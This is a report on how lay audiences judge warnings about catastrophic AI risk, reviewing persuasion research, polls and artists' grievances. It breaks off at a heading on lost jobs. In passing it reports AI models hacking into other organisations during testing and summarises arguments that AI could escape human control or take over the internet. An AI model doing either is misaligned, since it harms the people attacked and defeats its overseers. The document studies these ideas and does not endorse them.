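# How lay audiences interpret warnings about advanced AI and what makes those warnings credible

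## Warnings about advanced AI and the people who hear them

A catastrophic-risk warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, escape human control or end humanity. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have repeatedly made such claims to the public since 2023. Most listeners are lay people, with no professional or technical knowledge of AI. Many already have opinions about AI, often formed by other issues, such as a dispute over copied artwork or a lost job. Those opinions might make the warning easier or harder to believe, and some listeners may decide whether to believe it before they hear any reasons.

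Complaints about present harms concern damage that people attribute to AI already in use, such as the humiliation of a woman by a deepfake, a realistic fake image that someone made of her without her consent. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer essay about public outreach, names such women among those who feel AI's effects most directly, along with graduates looking for work in a disrupted job market. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a catastrophic-risk warning in September 2026. He said that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). A deepfake victim can show people the image and perhaps identify who made it, but few of Amodei's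 listeners can check his forecast, so their judgment of it depends heavily on what they think of him.

Some events that have already happened also resemble fears about what more capable AI systems might do. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing. Such fears predate the AI industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade. ABC7 Los Angeles sorts the modern scenarios into two groups: an AI that improves itself until it controls people, and an AI that a rogue state or criminals turn into a weapon.

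AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automated process adjusts each one billions of times until the outputs are good. Nobody can then tell from the weights what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions. Training also acts only on outward behaviour, and the inner drives it produces may only resemble what the trainers wanted. Similarly, evolution favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but it gave them a liking for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener without energy. An AI with more power than it had in training might pursue something equally far from human welfare. It could harm people without malice, just as people who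 clear an orangutan's forest usually want only the land. According to the argument, if the AI could out-think humans, copy itself and work without rest, it would win any conflict, by means that nobody can name beforehand. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) criticises the argument and treats its main premises as open.

### Who has issued the warnings

The best-known warning about advanced AI is one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published it on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. According to the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement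 is brief because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted everyone to see how many experts shared that concern.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI drew much of its credibility from its signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though nobody from Meta's leadership signed. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center called it crucial to address the harms people already feel, and also asked for foresight about later systems.

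*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, makes a much stronger claim than the 2023 statement. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human abilities, with anything like current methods, every person on Earth will die. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, and they wrote for "key decision-makers and regular people". They present this outcome as nearly certain and demand that nobody build superintelligence, whereas the 2023 statement gives no probability and calls only for the risk to be a priority. A person could consistently accept the statement and reject the book's argument, so a poll about the statement is poor evidence of how the public would respond to the book.

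The heads of AI companies have become more insistent in their warnings. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up" and argued that the money to be made from AI makes restraint very hard (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September he called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should go more slowly than it otherwise could. Later that month both men urged world leaders to cooperate on governing the technology, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026). Both men know the systems well, but their companies sell them and were preparing to list their shares when the warnings came out.

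Employees of AI companies have also given warnings, some on leaving and some while still employed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development, according to a report on one of that September's resignations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In the same week as that resignation, the researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

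### A conjecture about losing the audience

Few lay people spend much time thinking about arguments over advanced AI. Transformer writes that most people outside Silicon Valley know AI as a symbol of what billionaires are doing to everyone else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that much of the public sees AI as part of a larger set of pressures that make life less stable. They infer this from survey patterns, chiefly that richer people are both more hopeful about AI and more trusting of institutions. These patterns are consistent with their interpretation but do not establish it.

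Kross (2024) asked whether anyone could honestly bring the argument that AI could cause human extinction to a mass audience, in *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, posted on 21 January 2024 to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Another user, Rohin Shah, had expected that wide outreach would succeed only by spreading false beliefs. Kross proposed a modest message: people need not be experts to find the effort to build AGI frightening, and if the experts disagree, an unnecessary delay is a smaller mistake than extinction. Kross added that the case has to be right the first time, because the first thing an audience hears tends to fix the conversation.

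A participant, Rana Dexsin, replied that for some audiences the first thing had already happened. In many of Dexsin's less technical circles, AI meant "mass stealing to create a class divide", and a speaker who implied that the technology had any substance, good or bad, would "instantly lose". At best, listeners would conclude that the flood of stolen and soulless work was about to get worse. Quieter people in those circles worried that institutions were giving AI responsibilities it could not yet handle. Dexsin thought a speaker would lose with them too at the first hint of machines exceeding human intelligence, before getting a chance to explain that the claim was about the future.

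Dexsin expected a different difficulty with casual users of image generators who have no strong feelings about them. They might laugh good-naturedly at the warning, and quiet repetition might reach them. But complaints about "art theft" and "laundering bias" spread more easily, and these users could confuse the extinction argument with them, either by accident or because opponents encouraged the confusion. Some would then take up the complaints, and others would reject the speaker for sounding like the complainers.

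The conjecture has two parts, which need different tests. In the hostile circles, it predicts that listeners will find the warning less believable because of a harm, film or group they associate with the word "AI". It also predicts that they will reject the warning because of its topic, before weighing its reasons. For the casual users, it predicts something closer to reinterpretation, where listeners agree with the warning but think it is about something else. A survey that recorded only agreement would miss this misunderstanding.

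This is the observation of one participant, Dexsin, who described it as seen "through heavy fog of war" and partly speculative, and gave no count of people or conversations. Kross answered that the proposal had always been aimed at people not already immersed in online arguments about AI, including those who see it as just another item in the headlines. Dexsin agreed and admitted to having confused the context. That concession concerned only whom Kross wanted to reach, so the description of the hostile circles remains an unproven account of a vocal group whose size nobody in the exchange knew. A commenter's remark that "Loud moralizers aren't normal people either," made under another post on outreach, *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, applies here.

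Anger about jobs or deepfakes could instead make the catastrophic claim more believable, since a person who already thinks AI companies are reckless needs less persuading. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people are feeling present troubles, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. McCoy has a campaign strategy to defend, and his claim is no better tested than Dexsin's.

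### Understanding, belief, salience and action

A warning can lose its audience in several ways. Listeners may misunderstand it, disbelieve it, believe it but consider the danger less important than other problems, or consider the danger important and still do nothing. Researchers who study floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents have long distinguished such responses. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, describe a sequence in which people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it applies to them, decide what to do and act.

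Understanding, in their sense, is the meaning a person attaches to the message, which may differ from what the speaker intended. A 50% probability can mean near certainty to one listener and rather unlikely to another. Mileti and Peek advise officials to give the hazard, the location, the time, the protective action and the source, because people who hear a vague message define the danger differently and respond to their own version of it. By that standard, the 2023 statement is strong on source but thin on the rest, with no account of how AI would cause extinction, no date, and no action for ordinary readers to take. Listeners have to supply the mechanism themselves, and may draw on a film or a grievance at work. The comparison has limits, since Mileti and Peek wrote about imminent local emergencies in which officials can tell residents which road to take.

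Whether people agree with a warning about AI doesn't show how dangerous they think AI is. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults about the CAIS statement and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it. The same people also estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A few high answers pulled the average up to 26%, while the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. Agreeing with the statement can be consistent with giving a low estimate, because someone might reasonably think that even a 1% chance of everyone dying should be a global priority. People who disagreed with the statement didn't necessarily think AI was safe, either. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that some of them accepted that AI might pose other risks.

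The form of the question also matters. In an earlier survey in April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered verbal categories instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of US adults chose "not at all likely" for extinction. Worry about AI in daily life hardly changed between the two surveys, so the different answer format is a more plausible cause of the gap in their extinction results than a sudden shift in opinion.

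Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people think important. It is relative because issues compete for people's limited time and attention, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. The outbreak of a war can push AI down the list without changing anyone's opinion of AI. In the 2025 surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet around 60% of people in various polls say that loss of control over AI concerns them. Rankings are also an imperfect measure of importance. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people who name the most important issue are mostly reporting what is going badly at the moment, so a ranking can miss an issue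 that matters a great deal to someone who does not yet see it as a problem.

Whether people act on a warning depends on more than whether they believe it. UCAR's *Social Context*, a training lesson for officials who issue warnings, states that people must see the recommended step as feasible and get past the thought that the danger will not reach them. People cannot evacuate from a superintelligence, so most can only vote, donate, write to a representative or protest, and each of these takes its own effort and habits. In March 2026, a San Francisco march against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. The small turnout does not show that the city disbelieved the warning, since not all of the 60% who express concern would march.

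People may also do more than a warning advises. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had told to leave, and 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Judged only by the number of people who left, the warning would have looked very successful. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Disaster Warning Messages*, Sutton, Kuligowski and colleagues argue, partly for this reason, that researchers should measure not only whether people intend to comply but also what they understood and how they decided.

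The timing of surveys also makes reactions to warnings harder to measure. People almost always pause between receiving an alert and acting on it, as the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) notes, and many use that time to check with friends and relatives. A survey that asks for a reaction a minute after presenting a warning about AI records people's responses before they have had any of those conversations.

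## How people judge a warning before weighing its reasons: the theory

Psychologists distinguish source credibility, which concerns the speaker, from message credibility, which concerns the content. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, trace this research back to the 1950s and divide source credibility into competence (whether the speaker can give correct information) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker is willing to). Before weighing the reasons for an AI warning, listeners could judge it by either of these, or by their feelings about AI itself. The theories differ on which matters most, and one implies that people who dislike AI will accept the warning more easily.

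### The speaker's reputation

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how readers respond when the same article is attributed to different sources. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read the submarine article under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read it under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Each article had two versions with opposite conclusions, and each name appeared under both.

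The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. When students trusted the source, opinions moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases (moves towards it minus moves away), compared with 6.6% when they distrusted it. They learned about equally well from both kinds of source, answering an average of 3.36 and 3.26 out of four factual questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". A hostile listener may likewise understand an AI warning and still reject it. But a lecturer had asked these students to read each article carefully, so the result may not apply to someone who scrolls past an interview with a company head.

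Students' existing opinions mattered about as much as the source's name. Students who already agreed with an article from a trusted source thought the facts justified its conclusion in 72% of cases, compared with 50% for students who disagreed or had no view. For distrusted sources, the figures were 51% and 37%.

Four weeks later, the gap between the sources had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by about 11 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by about 7. Psychologists call this rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people stop connecting a claim with its source faster than they forget the claim. If so, a warning that a listener dismissed because of the speaker could become more believable later, and a survey taken the same day would miss the change. Hovland and Weiss did not expect the effect when a speaker is so closely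 linked to a position that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind, which may well be true of the heads of AI companies.

The effect also varied by topic more than the average suggests. On the submarine question, the trusted source, Oppenheimer, had a net effect of 36% and *Pravda* had none, but on the future of cinemas the distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Without a neutral source for comparison, Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether trusted sources had made the message more persuasive or distrusted ones had made it less so. *When Do Sources Persuade?* (2022) adds that experiments with such pairs leave it unclear which characteristic of the source matters, and Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in far more than honesty. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) found conditions in which high credibility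 helped, hurt or made no difference, and pointed to the listener's initial opinion as an important influence.

### When listeners weigh the arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people change their minds by two routes. On the central route, they think through the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or a pleasant or unpleasant association, and need not think about the arguments. People who judge an AI warning before weighing its reasons would be using the peripheral route.

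Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested whether a personal stake decides which route people take. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students believed the university might introduce the exam the next year, when it would affect them, and half that it might do so in ten years. Half thought the recording came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half from a class at a local high school. Finally, half heard eight strong arguments, with statistics and other data, and half eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The table gives the students' average support for the exam in standard deviations, where 0 is the average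 of everyone tested.

| Possible start and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who heard no recording scored −0.18. Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, and the expert source raised it by only about 0.1. Among those who would be gone in ten years, the expert source raised support by about 0.7. Strong arguments raised it by about 0.3, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

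A listener who expects superintelligence only in a later generation's lifetime resembles the students in the ten-year group, and on this theory would judge a warning mainly by who gives it. But the students had no reason to doubt what they read about the exam's date, whereas the date of superintelligence is part of the disputed claim. Amodei's forecast of trouble within a year would give people a reason to examine his arguments only if they already partly believed him.

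The theory also complicates Dexsin's account of hostile circles. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators has a personal stake in AI, and so might examine the warning more closely than an indifferent person would. But a stake in copyright differs from a stake in extinction, and people need the ability to weigh arguments as well as a motive. Few lay people can assess whether training gives an AI drives that its makers did not intend, so even a worried listener may judge the warning by who gives it.

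Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern with likable and dislikable speakers who gave either two or six arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that listeners can count arguments without thinking about them, so they kept the number at eight and varied the quality.

Replications of a related result have been mixed. Cacioppo, Petty and a colleague reported in 1983 that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments than people who do not. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, tested this with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, but the predicted difference between the two groups did not appear. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then used a revised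 procedure with 1,219 people at nine sites and found the difference, though it was much smaller than in the study whose procedure they had copied. Neither project repeated the exam experiment, but both give reason to expect smaller effects than the table shows.

The routes are not fully separate either. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) count the listener's own point of view as part of credibility, alongside the speaker's expertise and bias. Collins (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship*, lists ways a speaker can influence someone who is thinking hard. The speaker may serve as evidence, as when an attractive person recommends a beauty product, and may also bias the listener's thoughts. Learning after the argument that the speaker is credible can make people more confident in the thoughts they have already had. Evidence that people respond to the speaker therefore does not show that they ignored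 the reasons.

### Dislike of a technology and its perceived risk

The more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is, even though useful technologies can be dangerous. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this to whether people liked the technology in general. They developed the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), which proposes that people derive both ratings from an overall good or bad feeling about the technology, because doing so takes less effort than weighing pros and cons.

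In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 among these students and −0.33 among those who could take their time (−1 would mean the two ratings were perfect opposites). The difference was in the expected direction, but its statistical significance was borderline.

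In the second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Individual answers were much less consistent. A text moved the intended rating in only half of all cases, and the other rating moved as the theory predicted in just 45% of those.

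Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same pattern, except that people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to think it riskier. They pointed out that neither their study nor the original shows that feeling is the cause. People might reach the second rating by inference, or take "risky" to mean "bad".

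The affect heuristic predicts that people who dislike AI because of theft or lost jobs should find it easier to believe that AI is dangerous, which is the opposite of what Dexsin expected. The exception in the replication may matter here, because some complaints about AI concern harm ("it takes people's work") and others concern low benefit ("its output is soulless rubbish"). Dexsin's hostile circles made both kinds, and the replication gives no reason to expect complaints about low benefit to make AI seem more dangerous. It is also a large step from these experiments to AI catastrophe, since participants rated the ordinary risks of familiar technologies, and a person can intensely dislike food preservatives without thinking they will end humanity.

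### Speakers whom listeners suspect of bias

Listeners may dislike the people who make AI rather than the technology. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how listeners treat a speaker with an evident reason to take one side. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small western town where the main employer's waste threatened a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with industry or with environmental interests, and some learned whether his audience was made up of company workers or of environmentalists and people in the tourist trade.

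Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect. A speaker has a knowledge bias if his background has distorted what he believes, and a reporting bias if pressure from the audience has distorted what he is willing to say. In both cases, the speech persuaded participants more when it went against their expectations, as when the candidate defended the river in front of the company's workers. Listeners who can't explain a speech by the speaker's background or audience tend to conclude that the facts explain it. Participants considered a speaker with a knowledge bias sincere but still discounted what he said.

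Wood tested the idea again with 288 women studying psychology. They read the views of a student called Jim H. on freedom of speech, then his arguments for or against restricting pornography on campus. He always took the side they opposed. Jim changed more minds when his position did not fit his earlier views, but the overall effect was only marginally significant, and neither the expected nor the unexpected position persuaded readers reliably more or less than the same arguments did when readers did not know his earlier views. Readers of the unexpected position also remembered fewer of his arguments. Wood suggested that they had concluded he was unbiased and saw less need to study the content. An early judgement can thus help a warning as well as hurt it. In 1975, however, Eagly and Chaiken had found that on subjects that mattered more to students, such as their future job market, students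 remembered more arguments from speakers who took an unexpected side.

Whether a warning is unexpected depends on the listener. People who expect chief executives to praise their products will hear a warning from Amodei or Altman as going against the speaker's interests. The theory predicts that they will be more persuaded by it than people who suspect that such warnings are marketing and so are not surprised to hear one.

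Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* that suspecting a speaker of bias differs from suspecting them of dishonesty. Laura Wallace gave Courthouse News the example of a grandmother who says that her grandson is the best soccer player around. Most people think she is honest but don't believe her. Listeners might likewise accept that researchers who have spent years on the dangers of AI, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, are sincere, and still suspect that long commitment has biased them. A survey that asks only whether people "trust" a speaker would not distinguish between the two suspicions.

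### When judging by the speaker is reasonable

For a listener who cannot check the argument behind a warning, the fact that a particular person chose to give it is evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the weight of that evidence. Relying on the speaker can therefore be reasonable, even though the experiments can make it look like laziness.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that before hearing any warning a listener thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is real. She thinks the head of an AI company would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, since he might have other reasons to speak. The probability that the danger is real and he warns of it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that it is not real and he warns anyway is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. After he warns, the probability that the danger is real is 0.08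 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%.

Suppose an employee resigns and gives the same warning. The listener thinks an employee would do this with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The same calculation gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045), so her belief rises to 40%. She has not examined an argument in either case, but it is reasonable for her to respond differently. The weight of a warning depends on the ratio between its probability if the danger is real and its probability if it is not, which is 1.33 for the company head and 6 for the employee.

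The insider's resignation is a costly signal, an act that requires giving up so much that few people would do it unless they believed what they were saying. Giving up a salary and shares is stronger evidence of belief than making a speech, though an employee who was about to join a rival anyway gives up little. A costly signal is also better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy, because an insider can be sincerely wrong. If the listener thinks the probability that an insider would resign over a danger that is not real is 0.2 instead of 0.05, her belief that the danger is real rises only to 14%.

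How the listener heard of the resignation also matters. The 40% figure assumes that she was thinking of one particular employee. Her conclusion would be different if 20 employees decided independently, each with the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, and journalists reported only that somebody had resigned. At least one resignation would be almost certain if the danger were real, but there would be a 64% chance of one even if it were not. The report would then raise her belief to about 15%.

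A grievance about AI can change such a calculation in two places. Anger about copied art might convince a listener that AI companies are reckless, so that she starts at 20% instead of 10%. It might also convince her that a company head would give the warning with probability 0.8 whether or not the danger was real. She then learns nothing from his warning and stays at 20%, while a listener without the grievance moves from 10% to 13%. She still believes in the danger more than the other listener does, but she finds the warning less credible. A survey taken only after the warning would wrongly suggest that her grievance had made it more persuasive.

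### Four predictions about people with a grievance

These theories, together with the disputes over AI, suggest four predictions about someone who already associates AI with theft, bias or job loss. More than one can be true of the same person.

The first is a discrediting effect, in which the association makes the warning less believable. Research on source credibility suggests this is likely where anger at AI extends to the people who give the warning. To test this, an experimenter could remind a random half of participants of copied art and the rest of something unrelated, then give everyone the same warning. The prediction would be supported if the reminded half moved less towards the warning, and weakened if they moved as much or more. To find out whether participants judged the warning before weighing its reasons, the experimenter would also need strong and weak versions of the argument,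 as in the exam study. People who reject both versions equally have probably not weighed the reasons, while people who respond to the better argument but remain doubtful have weighed them. The association may even give them an objection, since someone who thinks that AI only recombines stolen work has a reason to doubt that it could out-think humanity.

The same experiment could show that the reminder makes people more willing to believe the warning, as the affect heuristic predicts. A poll showing that people who are angry about jobs also fear catastrophe would be much weaker evidence, because some people worry about everything. The effect should therefore appear for AI but not for unrelated dangers such as a pandemic. If the reminder made people angrier at AI companies but didn't change their belief in a catastrophe, that would count against the prediction.

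Testing for reinterpretation requires asking people what they think a warning means, as well as whether they agree with it. Researchers could ask those who agree to describe in their own words what would happen and what should be done about it. If people with a grievance about work mostly described layoffs and employers' power, and wanted retraining or compensation, they would be agreeing with a different claim from the one the speaker made. If they described loss of human control or mass death as often as other listeners did, that would be evidence against reinterpretation. The questions have to be open, because people could infer what the speaker meant from a list of answers that includes extinction.

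The distraction hypothesis concerns an effect in the other direction, from the warning to the grievance. Attention is limited, so talk of catastrophe might draw concern away from present harms. Researchers could test this by having some people read a catastrophic-risk warning and others read something unrelated. If the hypothesis is right, those who read the warning should then think biased decisions or lost jobs less serious, or give less support to measures against them, than the others do. Equal or greater concern would count against the hypothesis. The affect heuristic gives a reason to expect greater concern, since a warning that makes AI seem worse should make its present harms seem worse too. Researchers would have to ask participants to rate each harm separately, because a harm can fall in a ranking without anyone becoming less concerned about it. The experiment would also miss distraction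 among journalists and legislators, who have limited space and time to give to AI. A listener who believes the distraction hypothesis has a motive to reject the warning as a diversion, so the belief itself would produce a discrediting effect.

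## What people hear in a warning: interviews, focus groups and open answers

Since 2023, researchers and pollsters have collected thousands of answers about AI in people's own words, but few concern a warning of catastrophe. Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their view of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but analysed only the explanations of those who disagreed with it. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026). Slingshot Strategies quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", but asked whether people trusted Musk to manage the risk, which invites opinions about Musk more than about the danger. Most of the evidence about how people interpret warnings is therefore indirect and comes from what they say about AI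 in general.

The word "AI" is part of the difficulty. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that it has no single meaning, because people use it for methods, products, industries and machines that do not exist yet, and switch between these meanings without noticing. Posters at protests against AI show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. A protester with a poster about water use who hears that AI could end humanity may be thinking of something quite different from what the speaker means. Luccioni and LaCroix argue from examples and do not measure how common this confusion is.

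### Copied art

Artists' main objection is that companies trained image generators on their work without asking. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) cites an argument that this is a theft of labour and not just a technical question of copyright. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) describes interviews in which 20 creative professionals said they wanted consent, credit and compensation.

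For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in the spring of 2024. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. They called the way it is trained "stealing", "theft" and "scummy", and several said its output had no soul. One no longer put art online and did not trust companies to respect an artist's choice to opt out. But many blamed the economic system more than the technology. One thought nobody would fear replacement if artists did not have to make a living from their art. Taylor and colleagues had also invited artists with positive views, but mostly critics came forward, and only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art.

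Professionals are at least as hostile. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 99% disliked generative AI, 80% felt they were competing with it and 54% said it had reduced their income. The first author, who is also an illustrator, recruited most of them through online contacts and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which probably attracted people with a complaint. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* describes a group with more mixed feelings, who see AI as both a threat to their jobs and a useful tool, and who would let their work be used for training without payment.

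Creative communities online also talk about AI in more practical ways than the surveys suggest. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,506 Reddit posts from 80 communities, written between April 2022 and February 2025. People mostly discussed how to use the tools, and talk of ethics surged only around major events. However, some of these communities are for people who make AI art, and the angriest artists may post elsewhere. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 15 Reddit communities devoted to opposing AI. The largest, r/antiai, received 47,035 posts in the 15 months after its first post in March 2025, and another, r/ArtistHate, received 17,966 between November 2022 and June 2026. These look like the hostile circles that Dexsin described. They are clearly active, but a count of posts does not show how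 many people write them.

No study of artists or creative communities appears to have tested whether anger about copied art changes how believable people find a catastrophic-risk warning. Jiang and colleagues asked about artists' use of AI, attitudes, work and careers, and Liu and colleagues studied what people know about AI tools. The nearest thing to evidence is an opinion posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted much of the work on AI risk. A user called schmittendorf wrote that AI art stands for everything the average person hates about the technology world, and that the movement's use of it "really does not help our case". If that is right, the warning would lose credibility because of the speaker, since listeners would be reacting to the speaker's associates and the pictures in the slides.

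Some people in that world have also sided against the artists. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a post on LessWrong, appeared during a mass protest by digital artists on the portfolio site ArtStation. Its author sympathised with artists who would lose income, but thought that nearly free, personalised entertainment was too valuable to restrict. An artist who read it would have had some reason to doubt that people who warn of AI catastrophe were allies.

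The interviews suggest that a warning that future AI will out-think humanity may sound like an advertisement to people with a low opinion of today's AI. A cartoonist told Taylor and colleagues that employers "falsely believe that AI is capable of replacing that type of work", and a comic artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues thought that AI images "look like crap". Luccioni and LaCroix directly charge that such warnings advertise AI, because saying that a technology could destroy civilisation certifies how powerful it is. But a game developer in the interviews described "the machines taking dream jobs away", which doesn't suggest a low opinion of what the machines can do. Artists with the same grievance thus disagree about how capable AI is, and that disagreement could affect their response to a warning more than the grievance does.

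### Bias

In research on AI, bias usually means that a system treats some groups worse than others. Taylor and colleagues review studies in which generative models stereotyped disabled, transgender and non-Western people, and in which safety filters suppressed comedians' material about minority identities. They also cite a US survey by Haimson and colleagues, in which women, disabled people, and transgender and non-binary people viewed AI more negatively than other groups did.

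Members of the public often use "bias" to mean political slant. *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the US pollster Civiqs, sorted 4,565 typed answers to the question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" by the main concern in each. About 7% of respondents chiefly complained of bias, and most of them meant political slant. These respondents came from both ends of the political spectrum, and many thought that programmers had put their own opinions into the system, on purpose or by accident.

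People with these two complaints could hear a warning of catastrophe differently. Someone who thinks AI repeats its programmers' politics imagines a machine that does what its makers tell it and so does not escape their control. Other respondents blamed the data. One wrote that flawed human beings produce it, and that models will pick up their prejudices and errors unless companies are careful. That person already accepts that an AI can learn behaviour nobody intended, which is an important step in the argument that humans could lose control of it. These are inferences from how people describe AI, since Civiqs did not ask how they would respond to a warning.

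People who study discrimination by AI systems may also hear the warning as a change of subject. Luccioni and LaCroix, for example, accept the distraction hypothesis and add that talk of an AI beyond human control hides who is responsible for present harms. This objection hardly appears in lay people's answers. One person who rejected the 2023 extinction statement told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a large threat at the moment, "though AI ethics is definitely undervalued".

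### Lost jobs

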